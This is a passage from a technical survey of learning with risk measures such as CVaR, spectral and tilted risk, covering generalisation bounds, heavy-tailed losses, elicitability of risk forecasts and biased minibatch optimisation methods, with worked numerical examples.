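e ≤ 2√(ln(4N)/(2n)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Here N is the permutation complexity of the class. It is the smallest number of orderings of the n examples needed to sort every model's losses from smallest to largest, averaged over random samples. Once we sort the examples by loss, those with a loss of at most r always come first, so the infinitely many values of r add nothing to the complexity.

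A finite class of |F| models needs at most |F| orderings, and often fewer. For example, suppose each model is right or wrong on each of three examples, and all eight patterns occur. Three orderings, 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, are enough to sort all eight. One ordering is enough even for an infinite class if every model is an increasing function of the same number.

The estimated distribution is then plugged into a risk measure. A distortion risk is the area under the curve g(P(L > r)). If losses lie between 0 and D and the slope of g is at most K, an error of at most e in each probability changes the area by at most D × K × e. K is 1 for the mean and 1/α for CVaR. For a finite class and the 0-1 loss, the errors are therefore of order √(ln|F|/n) for the mean and √(ln|F|/n)/α for CVaR. All the measures use the same estimated distribution, so their guarantees hold simultaneously. An evaluator can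 report the mean, the variance and CVaR at twenty levels from one test set, with no correction for the number of measures.

The last step is to minimise the estimated risk, and the excess risk is then at most twice the largest gap.

Leqi and colleagues compared five image classifiers on 50,000 test examples, which gives an e of about 0.016 at δ = 0.05. The bound on the error is then 0.016D for the mean and 0.33D for CVaR at α = 0.05. But they used cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, so the theorem applies only if the evaluator caps the loss at some D.

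This result does not cover the spectral risk with g(u) = √u, because the slope of √u is infinite at u = 0. If the true probability of a loss is zero and the estimate is 0.0001, the error in √u is 0.01, a hundred times as large. Khim and colleagues' result does not cover it either, because it requires w to be bounded. With 10,000 examples, √u gives the largest loss 100 times its weight in a plain average, and this ratio grows with n.

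The estimate is more accurate than these gaps in the theory suggest. The standard deviation of the estimate of a probability p is at most √(p/n), so small probabilities have small errors. Taking the square root multiplies the error by at most 1/√p, so the average error at each level r is at most 1/√n. For one fixed model, the plug-in estimate is therefore off by at most D/√n on average. Leqi and colleagues' argument does not give this bound because it applies the largest error e at every level.

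### Losses without an upper limit

Squared error, cross-entropy and the financial losses for which CVaR was designed can all be arbitrarily large. The difficulty of estimating CVaR then depends on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) gives a one-sided bound on the error of the plug-in estimate for a fixed model whose large losses become exponentially rare or rarer. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) also covers heavier tails, using an estimator that ignores any excess from losses above a preset cap.

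Holland and Haress (2021), in *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses*, proved guarantees for a whole learning procedure. The losses need only have finite variance, but the rank weights must be Lipschitz, which rules out CVaR and √u. At each step, the procedure estimates the loss distribution from a fresh batch of examples, then measures the weighted loss at randomly shifted parameters to find which way to move without computing a gradient.

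The procedure needs on the order of ε⁻⁸ examples to guarantee an excess risk of ε, so halving ε takes 256 times as many. Similar methods for the mean need ε⁻⁶, and the gap arises because most of the data go into estimating the distribution. Gradient-based methods already achieve ε⁻² for CVaR, and Holland and Haress mention several ways to improve their own rate.

*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* gives a guarantee for tilted risk when the loss may have infinite variance, but only for negative t. It assumes that E[L^(1+λ)] is finite for some λ between 0 and 1. The target is the ordinary expected loss, and the negative tilt keeps a few huge losses from dominating the sample average.

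A more negative t makes the estimate less noisy but biases it further below the mean. This bias is at most of order |t|^λ. Setting |t| to n^(−1/(1+λ)) balances noise and bias, and both then shrink like n^(−λ/(1+λ)). With finite variance (λ = 1) and 10,000 examples, t is about −0.01.

This result helps someone who wants the mean and distrusts large losses, which is the opposite of risk aversion. It has no counterpart for positive t when the tail is heavy. If P(L > r) falls like a power of r, then E[exp(tL)] is infinite for every positive t, and so is the true tilted risk. The sample value is always finite but keeps growing with the sample size.

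CVaR is finite whenever the mean is. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, worked out how accurately one can learn with it under the same weak assumption, E[L^(1+λ)] ≤ M. For a class of complexity d (its pseudo-dimension, which plays the role of a number of parameters), the model with the lowest plug-in CVaR has an excess CVaR of at most

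(C/α) × M^(1/(1+λ)) × [(d log n + log(1/δ))/n]^(λ/(1+λ))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C depends only on λ. If the variance is finite, λ = 1 and the rate is the usual 1/√n, apart from the logarithm. At λ = 0.5 it is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data. At λ = 0.1 it takes about 2,000 times as much. For time series whose dependence fades exponentially, n/log n replaces n.

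Mulumudi and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better. For example, suppose M = 1, λ = 0.5, n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, and the loss is 100 with probability 0.001 and zero otherwise. Then E[L^1.5] is exactly 1, and the true CVaR is 0.001 × 100/0.1 = 1.0. But 37% of samples contain no example with the large loss, and on those samples no estimator can distinguish the model from one whose loss is always zero. Estimating the CVaR as zero gives an error of 1.0, which equals n^(−1/3)/α, the rate in the bound.

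The factor of 1/α is therefore unavoidable here, even though 1/√α is enough for one model with bounded losses. The hard cases have losses that occur with probability much smaller than α and are correspondingly larger, which is impossible when losses are bounded.

To limit the effect of extreme observations, Mulumudi and colleagues proposed a truncated estimator with a cap of

B = (Mn)^(1/(1+λ))

The cap B is 100 in the example above. The mean excess above B is at most M/(λB^λ), which shrinks at the same rate as the error in the bound. Truncation therefore increases the error by at most a constant factor, and B rises with n so that the bias disappears in the limit. In practice, a learner rarely knows M or λ, so it has to guess the cap. Truncation also lowers an estimate that is already too low on average, by understating the losses that a risk-averse learner most wants to avoid.

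Capping the losses is not enough if someone has corrupted a fraction of the training data. Mulumudi and colleagues split the sample into blocks, cap the losses in each, and take the median of the blocks' estimates. A corrupted fraction ε then adds an error of order (Mε)^(λ/(1+λ))/α. They acknowledge that the method isn't practical for models with many parameters.

### Error from the threshold, and a choice that one example can change

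CVaR has a source of error that the mean lacks, because the learner must estimate the threshold η from the same data. Mulumudi and colleagues separate the two effects. The main part of the error is what would remain if the learner knew the true threshold, and it behaves like the error of an ordinary average. The rest comes from estimating the threshold and is at most of order

(1/α) × (log n/n)^((κ+1)/(2κ))

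Here the probability of a loss within a distance u of the threshold is about u^κ, so a larger κ means fewer losses near the threshold. If the loss has a positive density there, κ is 1 and this part is about (log n)/n, which agrees with how quickly the bias of the exponential loss shrinks. As κ grows, the rate slows towards 1/√n. The bias of the two-value loss shrinks at that rate because it has no losses near the threshold.

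The threshold can jump while CVaR barely changes, as it does for model B when α passes 0.1. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that whenever too little probability lies near the threshold, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can move the threshold by a fixed amount. They also show that the learned parameters become more sensitive to small contaminations as that probability shrinks.

Their strongest negative result is about choosing between two models. For any p between 1 and 2, they construct a loss distribution with a finite p-th moment under which one model has a strictly lower true CVaR than the other. With probability at least about n^(1−p), up to a constant and logarithmic factors, the learner draws a sample on which adding or removing one example reverses the choice. At p = 1.5 and n = 10,000, n^(1−p) is 1%, and the logarithmic factors reduce the bound further. They built the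 distribution to produce these reversals, so the result doesn't show how often they happen on real data.

Mulumudi and colleagues contrast this with minimising the mean, but heavy tails can distort the sample mean too. One loss of size n raises the average of n losses by 1, and one loss of size αn does the same to their CVaR. Suppose α = 0.1, n = 10,000 and P(L > r) = r^(−1.5) for r of at least 1. The chance that at least one loss exceeds 10,000, enough to raise the mean by 1, is about 1%, while the chance that at least one exceeds 1,000, enough to raise CVaR by 1, is about 27%.

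### Bounds that depend on the training method

Uniform convergence bounds cover every model in a class, including those that training would never find, which makes them very loose for large neural networks. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, derived bounds that depend on how much the trained model reveals about its training data.

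In their setup, a researcher draws n pairs of examples and tosses a coin for each pair, to decide which example goes into the training set and which into a validation set. After training, the model makes predictions for all 2n examples. Let I be the information that these predictions carry about the coin tosses, given the examples. For losses between 0 and 1, the average difference between validation CVaR and training CVaR is at most

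min(1/(α√n), 2/√(αn)) × √(2I)

The proof allows for each set having its own best threshold, without adding a separate term for the search over thresholds. If the predictions carry no information about the tosses, I is zero and so is the average difference. For α below 0.25, the smaller of the two factors is 2/√(αn). At α = 0.01 it is a fifth of the other, and it scales as 1/√α, as it does for a single fixed model.

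For a χ² ball of radius r, the corresponding factor is 2√(1 + 2r)/√n. If r is just large enough for the ball to cover every group with a share of at least α, the factor becomes 2/√(αn), so the two objectives have the same bound.

The bound is only useful if I is small. If the predictions reveal every coin toss, I is n × ln 2 and the bound is above 1 for every α, which is uninformative because the difference can never exceed 1. I can be close to n × ln 2 for a network that fits its training examples almost perfectly and does noticeably worse on others.

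Futami and Fujisawa tested the approach with a vision transformer, a type of neural network for images, on the CelebA dataset of celebrity faces. They had to estimate the information by retraining the network repeatedly, and the resulting figure was far above the observed difference at every sample size. They set their confidence level to 0.2, which in their notation means averaging the worst 80% of losses, so the experiment gives little evidence about small tails. A complete guarantee must also include the error of the validation CVaR, which is of order 1/√n for a fixed model.

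### Can held-out data rank forecasts of CVaR?

Sometimes a model's output is a forecast of risk, such as an insurer's estimate of the average cost of a customer's worst 5% of years. We can compare two forecasters of the mean by their average squared error on new data, because the true mean minimises expected squared error. For value at risk, the right score is (1 − α)(L − η) when the loss L exceeds the forecast η, and α(η − L) otherwise. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if it has a score whose expected value is lowest only for the correct forecast.

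CVaR is not elicitable, meaning that no score has an expected value that is lowest only when the forecast equals the true CVaR. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) describes Tilmann Gneiting's proof. If such a score existed, the same forecast would have the lowest expected score under any two loss distributions with the same CVaR. It would also be best for a mixture of them, because the expected score under the mixture is a weighted average of the other two. The mixture would then need to have the same CVaR, but it can have a different one.

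At α = 0.2, a constant loss of 3.0 has a CVaR of 3.0. The loss of model B, which is 0.5 on nine examples and 5.5 on the tenth, also has a CVaR of 3.0. In an equal mixture of the two, the loss is 5.5 in 5% of cases, 3.0 in 50% and 0.5 in 45%. The CVaR of the mixture is (0.05 × 5.5 + 0.15 × 3.0)/0.2 = 3.625 rather than 3.0, so no such score can exist. Variance has no such score either, for the same reason.

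A score does exist for CVaR and value at risk together. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved this, and extended it to spectral risks that average finitely many CVaRs, provided that the forecaster also reports the quantile for each level. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of such scores for financial returns. Rewritten for losses, and without an optional term for the threshold, one of them becomes

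S(η, c, L) = e^(−c) × [η + (L − η)₊/α − c − 1]

where η is the forecast of value at risk and c the forecast of CVaR. The expected value of η + (L − η)₊/α is F(η), which is lowest at the true value at risk, where it equals the true CVaR. Call that value R. What remains is e^(−c)(R − c − 1), whose slope in c is e^(−c)(c − R), so it is lowest at c = R. For model B at α = 0.2 with η = 0.5, the expected score is −0.041 at c = 2.5, −0.050 at c = 3.0 and −0.045 at c = 3.5.

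Two teams that forecast only CVaR therefore cannot determine whose forecasts are better by averaging a score. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) also concludes that only joint forecasts of CVaR and the quantile can be compared. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* suggests fixing the quantile first, because CVaR is then the mean of the losses beyond it and ordinary methods for means apply.

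Comparing two classifiers by the CVaR of their own losses differs from comparing risk forecasts, because neither classifier forecasts its risk. The evaluator can compute both CVaRs on the same test set, or choose a threshold η for each model on separate data and then average η + (L − η)₊/α over the test set. The second method gives an ordinary average with one term per example, so the usual standard errors and paired tests apply. Its expected value is never below the true CVaR, and a slightly wrong threshold raises it only a little. For the exponential loss at α = 0.1, using η = 2.5 instead of the correct 2.30 raises the expected value from 3.30 to 3.32.

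Fissler and colleagues show why it is better to compare forecasts than to check each one for correctness. They simulated daily returns whose mean changed from day to day. One forecaster knew each day's mean, while the other used only the long-run distribution of returns. In 10,000 runs of 250 days each, the traditional tests that banks use tended to accept the less informed forecasts, because those forecasts were correct given what the forecaster knew. A test based on the joint score compares the two forecasters directly and can show that the better-informed forecasts are more useful. The choice of score is still open, since many scores satisfy the condition and can rank two wrong forecasts differently.

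## Training on minibatches when gradient estimates are biased, from 2017

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a small sample, such as a minibatch, is too low on average. Even if the CVaR of the n training examples is the right objective, the CVaR of m random examples from those n is a biased estimate of it, and the minibatch gradient is a biased estimate of the objective's gradient. Some remedies proposed since 2017 remove the bias but make each step noisier or require more computation, while others leave the bias in place and bound the resulting error.

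### What a minibatch estimates

Suppose ten training examples have losses of 1 through 10. At α = 0.2 their CVaR is the average of 9 and 10, which is 9.5. In a minibatch of five, the worst fifth is one example, so the minibatch CVaR is the largest of the five losses. The table gives the average of this minibatch CVaR over all minibatches drawn without replacement.

| Minibatch size m | Tail examples, αm | Average minibatch CVaR |
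|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 7.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 9.17 |
| 10 | 2 | 9.50 |

With one example per minibatch, the CVaR is that example's loss, so training reduces to ERM whatever the value of α.

The gradients are biased too. Across all minibatches of five, the largest loss belongs to the example with loss 10 in 50% of cases, the one with loss 9 in 28%, and the one with loss 8 in 14%. The average minibatch gradient weights the examples in these proportions, while the gradient of the true CVaR gives the top two a weight of one half each. Training on these minibatches therefore minimises a different risk measure, the expected largest loss among five random examples. This is a spectral risk, because its weights never decrease as losses increase. For large datasets it is called the extremile, which *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2022)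 lists as a standard spectral risk.

The effect on the trained model can be large or small. In the earlier example of predicting one number under squared error, where the true value is 0 in 90% of cases and 10 in the rest, minimising CVaR at α = 0.2 gives 5. Training on minibatches of five gives 4.1 instead, and minibatches of fifty give 4.99.

### Training the threshold along with the model

CVaR is the minimum over η of an ordinary average, η plus 1/α times the mean excess over η. If η is trained as an extra parameter, the minibatch gradient is unbiased at any size. Fan and colleagues trained linear classifiers in this way when they introduced the average top-k loss in 2017. With one example per step, the method is:

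1. Draw an example at random and compute its loss L.
2. If L is above η, move the parameters by (γ/α)∇L downhill and raise η by γ′(1/α − 1), where γ and γ′ are the two step sizes.
3. Otherwise, leave the parameters alone and lower η by γ′.

At α = 0.2, η rises by four units when a loss is above it and falls by one otherwise, so it settles where about a fifth of the losses are above it.

The drawback is that few examples affect the model, and each of these has a very large effect. At α = 0.01 with the correct threshold, 53% of minibatches of 64 contain no example above η and leave the model unchanged. An example above η counts a hundred times as much as it would under ERM.

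Levy and colleagues showed that, when the loss is convex, this method is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest CVaR using on the order of 1/(α²ε²) gradients, compared with 1/ε² for ERM. α is squared because the guarantee must allow for a threshold that is too low, which gives nearly every example a multiplier of 1/α. In their test on images of digits, training the threshold with minibatches of 500 worked as well as using the minibatch CVaR directly at α = 0.02, but did progressively worse as α fell to 0.0002.

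### Accepting the bias

Levy and colleagues studied an alternative, which computes the CVaR of each minibatch as if it were the whole dataset and follows its gradient. Kawaguchi and Lu had proposed essentially the same procedure in 2020, keeping only the k largest losses in each minibatch, but they did not relate it to CVaR.

Levy and colleagues proved that if losses lie between 0 and B, the average minibatch CVaR is below the true value by at most a constant times

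B/√(αm)

If the losses have no gaps around the threshold, the bias shrinks at a rate of 1/m instead. The bound on the bias is B√((1 + r) log m/m) for the worst average over a χ² ball of radius r, and B²/(λm) when the ball is replaced by a penalty of λ per unit of χ² divergence.

A minibatch gradient of this kind is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, so it cannot be larger than the largest of them. Its variance is at most of order 1/(αm), so larger minibatches allow proportionally larger steps, up to a point, with about the same total computation.

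The table compares how many gradients each approach needs to come within ε of the objective's lowest value when the losses are convex. It leaves out logarithms and constants such as B.

| Method | CVaR at level α | χ² ball of radius r | χ² penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All n examples at every step | n/ε² | n/ε² | n/ε² |
| Model and threshold together | 1/(α²ε²) | – | 1/(λ²ε²) |
| Sampling hard examples more often | n/ε² | rn/ε² | – |
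| Multilevel estimator | 1/(αε²) | r/ε³ | 1/(λε²) |
| Lower bound | 1/(αε²) | r/ε² | 1/(λε²) |

With a million examples, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the CVaR column gives ten billion gradients for full-data steps, a million for training the threshold and 100,000 for the multilevel estimator. ERM needs about 10,000. The lower bound applies to any method that uses only the losses and gradients of randomly drawn examples, so in the worst case such a method needs 1/α times as many gradients to minimise CVaR as ERM does to minimise the average loss.

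Plain minibatch steps also reach a total of 1/(αε²) examples, but only if the loss is smooth and the bias shrinks quickly enough. Otherwise, each minibatch must contain about 1/(αε²) examples to make the bias small, and the total rises to 1/(αε⁴).

The multilevel estimator, which Levy and colleagues adapted from work by Blanchet and Glynn, has the same bias as a very large minibatch but uses far fewer examples on average. It works as follows:

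1. Choose a level J at random, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on up to a maximum.
2. Draw m₀ × 2ᴶ examples and compute the minibatch gradient on the first m₀.
3. Compute the gradient on all the examples drawn, and subtract the average of the gradients on their two halves. This estimates how much the expected gradient changes when the minibatch doubles to that size.
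4. Divide that difference by the probability of the chosen level, and add it to the gradient from step 2.

Dividing each level's difference by the probability of drawing that level makes its average contribution equal to the full expected difference. These expected differences add up to the total change between a minibatch of m₀ examples and the largest minibatch. With m₀ = 10 and a maximum size of 10,240, the estimator uses 110 examples per step on average.

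The estimates are noisy, however. Suppose the same method is used to estimate the CVaR of the ten losses from 1 to 10, with a base of five and one level. If the draw splits the losses into 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, the halves have CVaRs of 10 and 8, so the correction is 9.5 − 9 = 0.5. The estimate is 10.5 or 8.5, depending on which half comes first. These average to 9.5, the exact CVaR, but 10.5 is higher than every loss in the data.

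For the χ² ball, Levy and colleagues show that the variance of the minibatch gradient need not shrink as m grows, and that the multilevel correction can also be too noisy. They instead use the fact that the worst average over the ball is the minimum over λ of the penalised objective plus λr. They train θ and λ together on a series of ranges of λ, each half as large as the last. This gives the r/ε³ in the table, and nobody had closed the gap to the lower bound when they wrote. In practice, they suggest choosing λ directly by validation, since people rarely know the right radius.

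### Minibatches against the full data

Levy and colleagues tested these methods by training linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. One task was ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The other mixed 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones.

On ImageNet at α = 0.1, minibatches of 500 or 5,000 brought the training CVaR within 2% of its best value in 9 passes through the data. Minibatches of 10 took 20 passes, and full-data steps took 245. Across both tasks and all three objectives, the best minibatch size needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than full-data steps. The difference in running time was similar. With the χ² penalty on ImageNet, minibatches of 5,000 took 16.5 minutes and full-data steps took 380.

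Levy and colleagues describe the bias as negligible even for minibatches of about ten. That is roughly true on ImageNet. On the digits, training never came within 2% of the optimum with minibatches of ten for the χ² penalty or minibatches of fifty for the χ² ball. It is safer to conclude that minibatches of a few hundred worked in all of these tests.

These results are better than the theory predicts, since its bounds are nearly vacuous at such small batch sizes. To find out why, Levy and colleagues took the models trained with minibatches of ten and compared the full objective with its average over small minibatches. The difference was large, as the theory allows, yet the models nearly minimised the full objective. One explanation, which they did not test, is that the bias is about the same for every model near the optimum, so it lowers the objective without moving the minimum much.

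The multilevel estimator has a better guarantee but did worse in practice. With the χ² penalty, its noise required small steps, so it did not come within 2% of the optimum on either task in the time allowed.

On new data, the robust objectives lowered the loss on the worst group of digits by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM, with little effect on average loss or accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss on the ten worst classes fell by 5% to 10% and accuracy on them rose by about four points, but average accuracy fell by about one point and average loss rose by up to 10%. Loss improved more clearly than accuracy, as criterion collapse would suggest. Levy and colleagues chose the objectives' settings using validation data with group labels, so the results do not show what a team without such labels would achieve.

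### Sampling the hard examples more often

Another way to avoid the 1/α multiplier is to sample tail examples more often. In the reweighting form of CVaR, an opponent chooses weights q on the examples, each capped at 1/(αn). If the learner samples examples with probabilities q, the plain average of the sampled gradients is an unbiased estimate of the weighted gradient. For the ten losses from 1 to 10, the best q draws the losses 9 and 10 half the time each, so even a minibatch of one has an expected loss of 9.5.

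Computing q requires all n losses, so it isn't available in advance. Sebastian Curi and colleagues, in work first posted in 2019, train a sampler alongside the model. After each draw, the sampler estimates the drawn example's loss as its observed loss divided by the probability of drawing it, and estimates every other loss as zero. This gives an unbiased estimate of the full list of losses. The sampler then raises the probabilities of examples with high estimates and adjusts all the probabilities to respect the cap and sum to one. Namkoong and Duchi used a similar scheme for the χ² ball in 2016.

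Each draw gives information about one example, so the worst-case bound grows with n. According to Levy and colleagues, the proof for Curi's sampler covers a version that takes too much computation, not the practical approximation. But in Curi's own comparisons, the approximation did better than training the threshold.

Levy and colleagues also ran a method of this type on the digits, where it outperformed their minibatch method, by a wide margin for the χ² ball. They explain this by noting that n in the bound stands in for the sum of the squared losses, which depends mainly on the few examples the model still gets wrong once it fits most of the data. By the same argument, the advantage should shrink on a task such as ImageNet, where the linear classifier got more than 10% of 1.2 million training examples wrong.

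### Sorting every loss, or remembering them

The bias disappears if the learner computes all n losses before each step. Leqi and colleagues take a similar approach to training on distortion risks, weighting each example according to the empirical distribution of the losses, and prove a convergence guarantee. Each step requires computing n losses, sorting them in about n log n operations, and computing the gradients of all examples with nonzero weight.

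Some distortion risks, such as the human risk, have weights that fall over part of the range of losses. Minimising them can be a non-convex problem even when every loss is convex. Suppose two examples have losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², and the smaller loss has a weight of 0.75. At θ = 0 both losses are 1, so the risk is 1. At θ = 0.5 the losses are 0.25 and 2.25, so the risk is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 2.25 = 0.75. By symmetry it is also 0.75 at θ = −0.5. These two points are separate minima with a higher risk between them, and the starting point determines which one training finds.

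For spectral risks, Mehta and colleagues avoid sorting at every step. They first proved a limit on how well plain minibatch training does. Its error is at most a term that vanishes with more steps plus

2CB(n − m)/n

where C is the largest gap between the spectrum and equal weights, and B is the largest spread of losses. This term does not fall with longer training. It is a loose bound: for CVaR at α = 0.2, with 64 of 10,000 examples in each minibatch, it is about 8B, although no model can be worse than another by more than B. The bound of Levy and colleagues is much tighter in this case.

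Their algorithm, LSVRG, sorts all the losses only once in a while. At each sort, it fixes a weight qᵢ for every example, stores the current parameters as a checkpoint θ̄, and computes the full weighted gradient ḡ there. Between sorts, it draws one example i at a time and steps along

n qᵢ [∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇Lᵢ(θ̄)] + ḡ

On average this equals the weighted gradient at θ under the stored weights. Its noise vanishes as θ approaches θ̄, because the bracket goes to zero. The learner can therefore keep a constant step size, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round (linear convergence).

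The proof covers only a smoothed objective that penalises the opponent for uneven weights, and the required penalty grows with n. In tests without smoothing on four small regression datasets, LSVRG converged linearly for the mean, the extremile and a spectral risk with exponential weights. For CVaR at α = 0.5, it was no faster than plain minibatch steps, and the order of the losses was still changing after 64 passes.

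A two-example problem shows why CVaR is hard for such methods. Let the losses be

L₁ = (θ − 1)² and L₂ = (θ + 1)² + 1

and let α = 0.5, so that CVaR is the larger loss. The minimum is at θ = −0.25, where both losses are 1.56. Starting at θ = 0, L₂ is larger and gets all the weight. If training runs to convergence before the next sort, it ends at θ = −1. There L₁ is 4 and L₂ is 1, so L₁ gets all the weight and the next round ends at θ = 1. The parameters jump between −1 and 1 forever. Shorter rounds reduce the jumps but not their cause, which is that the weights switch completely wherever two losses tie.

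Mehta and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on 20,000 wildlife photographs from the iWildCam dataset, where plain minibatch steps failed to converge. The CVaR model had lower test losses than ERM only above about the 95th percentile of losses, and generally higher losses below it. The models trained with the extremile and the exponential weights had lower test losses than ERM over most of the distribution.

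Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2023) proposed a successor called Prospect in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction*. It keeps a table of the last loss computed for each example and updates an entry at every step, instead of occasionally sorting fresh losses. It also stores each example's last gradient and weight and uses them to reduce noise, as LSVRG does with its checkpoint. As the parameters settle, the stored losses approach the true ones, and both the bias and the noise go to zero.

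Prospect has one step size to tune. With convex, smooth losses and an L2 penalty on the parameters, it converges linearly for any positive smoothing penalty ν. If all the losses differ at the optimum of the unsmoothed problem, a small enough ν leaves that optimum unchanged. In the two-example problem the losses are equal at the optimum, so smoothing does move it. With a penalty of ν/2 times the squared distance of the weights from one half each, the minimum is at

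θ = −1/(4 + ν)

which is −0.2 for ν = 1 instead of −0.25.

In regression tests, plain minibatch training failed to converge at any step size, while Prospect converged at least as fast as competing methods. Better optimisation did not always produce a better model. On an income-prediction task, plain minibatch training stopped far from the optimum, but its predictions differed less between racial groups than Prospect's did. On Amazon reviews with a spectral risk, the worst group's error was 77.4% for Prospect and 77.5% for a competing method.

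The table of gradients also limits the method to small models. A linear model needs only one stored number per example, because each gradient is that number times the input. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so storing a gradient for each of 50,000 training images would take about two terabytes.

*SOREL* (Ge and Jiang, 2024) handles the switching weights without smoothing the objective. It alternates between two updates. The first moves the weights towards the largest losses but penalises distance from their previous values, so they cannot switch all at once. The second fixes the weights and improves the parameters with noise-reduced steps like those of LSVRG, while also keeping the parameters near their previous values. In the two-example problem, the weights gradually move to 0.375 and 0.625. The best θ for those weights is −0.25, where the two losses are equal and the weights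 stop moving.

Ge and Jiang proved that, for convex losses with a strongly convex regulariser such as an L2 penalty, the squared distance to the true optimum falls below ε after about n/√ε gradients. Reducing the squared error a hundredfold therefore takes about ten times as many gradients, whereas a linearly convergent method would need a fixed number of extra rounds. Up to a logarithmic factor, no method that uses the full data at every step can improve on this rate for problems of this form.

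In Ge and Jiang's experiments on five regression datasets, LSVRG and Prospect often stopped short of the optimum, while SOREL reached it every time. They ran LSVRG and Prospect without smoothing, as earlier experiments had done for LSVRG, so Prospect's guarantee did not apply. Prospect used fewer examples on one dataset but took much longer to run, because it recomputes all n weights at every step.

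### Learning the weights for each minibatch

*Meta-Learning Mini-Batch Risk Functionals* (Tyo and Lipton, 2023) replaces the formula for weighting the losses in a minibatch with trainable weights. The method sorts the 100 losses in each minibatch and multiplies them by 100 non-negative weights that add up to one. To update those weights, it copies the network, trains the copy for five steps with the current weights, and computes the copy's target risk on 2,000 validation examples. It differentiates through all five steps to find how each weight affected that risk, then discards the copy and trains the original network for one step.

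They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured each target risk on test data. Warm-up means training with ordinary ERM for the first half of the run.

| Target risk | ERM | Target risk on each minibatch | The same after warm-up | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 2.301 | 1.917 | 1.773 | 1.721 |
| Mean-variance | 0.342 | 0.329 | 0.327 | 0.348 |
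| Human risk | 0.595 | 0.576 | 0.575 | 0.606 |

The learned weights were best of the four for CVaR but worst for mean-variance and human risk. Training for CVaR lowered accuracy from 91.1% with ERM to 68.2% when CVaR was computed on each minibatch, 79.1% with warm-up and 85.5% with learned weights.

The learned weights started out almost equal and gradually shifted towards the largest losses, with the most weight on the very largest. Much of the gain seems to come from delaying the focus on large losses, since warm-up alone gave almost three-quarters of the improvement over using CVaR from the start. Bias is a less likely explanation, because each minibatch had ten tail examples, enough to make the bias of CVaR small for most loss distributions.

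Each real step on 100 examples also uses 500 training examples for the copy and 2,000 for validation, so the method processes 26 times as many examples as ordinary training. Differentiating through the steps adds further computation.

Tyo and Lipton also tested the method on mislabelled data. With half the training labels replaced at random, weights trained to lower the average validation loss raised accuracy from 60.7% to 69.5%, even though the validation labels were just as noisy. A method that was given the amount of noise reached 76.9%.

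### Tilted risk and the ratio of two averages

The tilted risk has no threshold at which weights jump, but its minibatch gradient is still biased. Its gradient is a ratio of expectations:

∇R_t = E[exp(tL)∇L] / E[exp(tL)]

A minibatch gives unbiased estimates of the numerator and the denominator, but the ratio of the two estimates is biased. Model B has nine losses of 0.5 and one of 5.5. At t = 1, the large loss should get 94% of the weight. A minibatch of five drawn without replacement includes it half the time and then gives it 97% of the weight, so its average weight is 49%. With minibatches of one, its average weight is 10%, as under ERM.

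The usual remedy is a running estimate Z of the denominator. At each step the learner updates

Z ← (1 − β)Z + β × (minibatch average of exp(tL))

and divides the minibatch average of exp(tL)∇L by Z. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old values fade. Li and colleagues included a minibatch method of this kind when they proposed tilted ERM in 2020. If Z equals the true average, the estimate is unbiased even for one example at a time. In the example above, Z would be 25.95, and the large loss would enter a step with a weight of 9.4 while each small loss would have a weight of 0.06. A small β makes Z steady but lets it lag behind the model, and a large β brings back the bias.

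The moving average is closely related to training a threshold η. The tilted risk is an optimised certainty equivalent (OCE), so the learner can minimise η plus the average of (exp(t(L − η)) − 1)/t over θ and η together. A gradient step on η with step size γ′ changes η by γ′(exp(t(L − η)) − 1). If Z = exp(tη), the step changes Z to approximately (1 − tγ′)Z + tγ′exp(tL), which is the moving average with β = tγ′. Minimising over θ and η together gives unbiased gradients for every OCE.

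The practical problem is that the weights can be very large. At t = 1, an example whose loss is 5 above η has weight e⁵, or about 148. CVaR weights never exceed 1/α. Levy and colleagues define a compromise, a CVaR with a relative-entropy penalty on the opponent's reweighting. Its weights grow exponentially with the loss until they reach 1/α and then stay there. It differs from CVaR by at most λ log(1/α), where λ is now the size of the entropy penalty. If α is 1/n or less, the cap has no effect on a sample of n, and the measure is exactly the tilted risk with t = 1/λ. Levy and colleagues used this version in their proofs because it is smooth, but used ordinary CVaR in their experiments.

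### Guarantees for losses that are not convex

Most of the guarantees above do not cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. The convergence proofs for LSVRG, Prospect and SOREL all assume convex losses, and their developers left the non-convex case to future work. In 2018, Aaron Defazio and Léon Bottou found that naively applying this kind of variance reduction to modern deep networks fails.

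Levy and colleagues' bounds on the bias and variance of minibatches do not depend on convexity, so the average minibatch CVaR is also close to the full CVaR for a network. But their bounds on the number of gradients needed assume convexity. Without it, gradient steps are usually guaranteed to reach only a nearly stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. A point that is nearly stationary for the minibatch objective may not be nearly stationary for the full objective, because two functions can have nearly equal values but quite different slopes.

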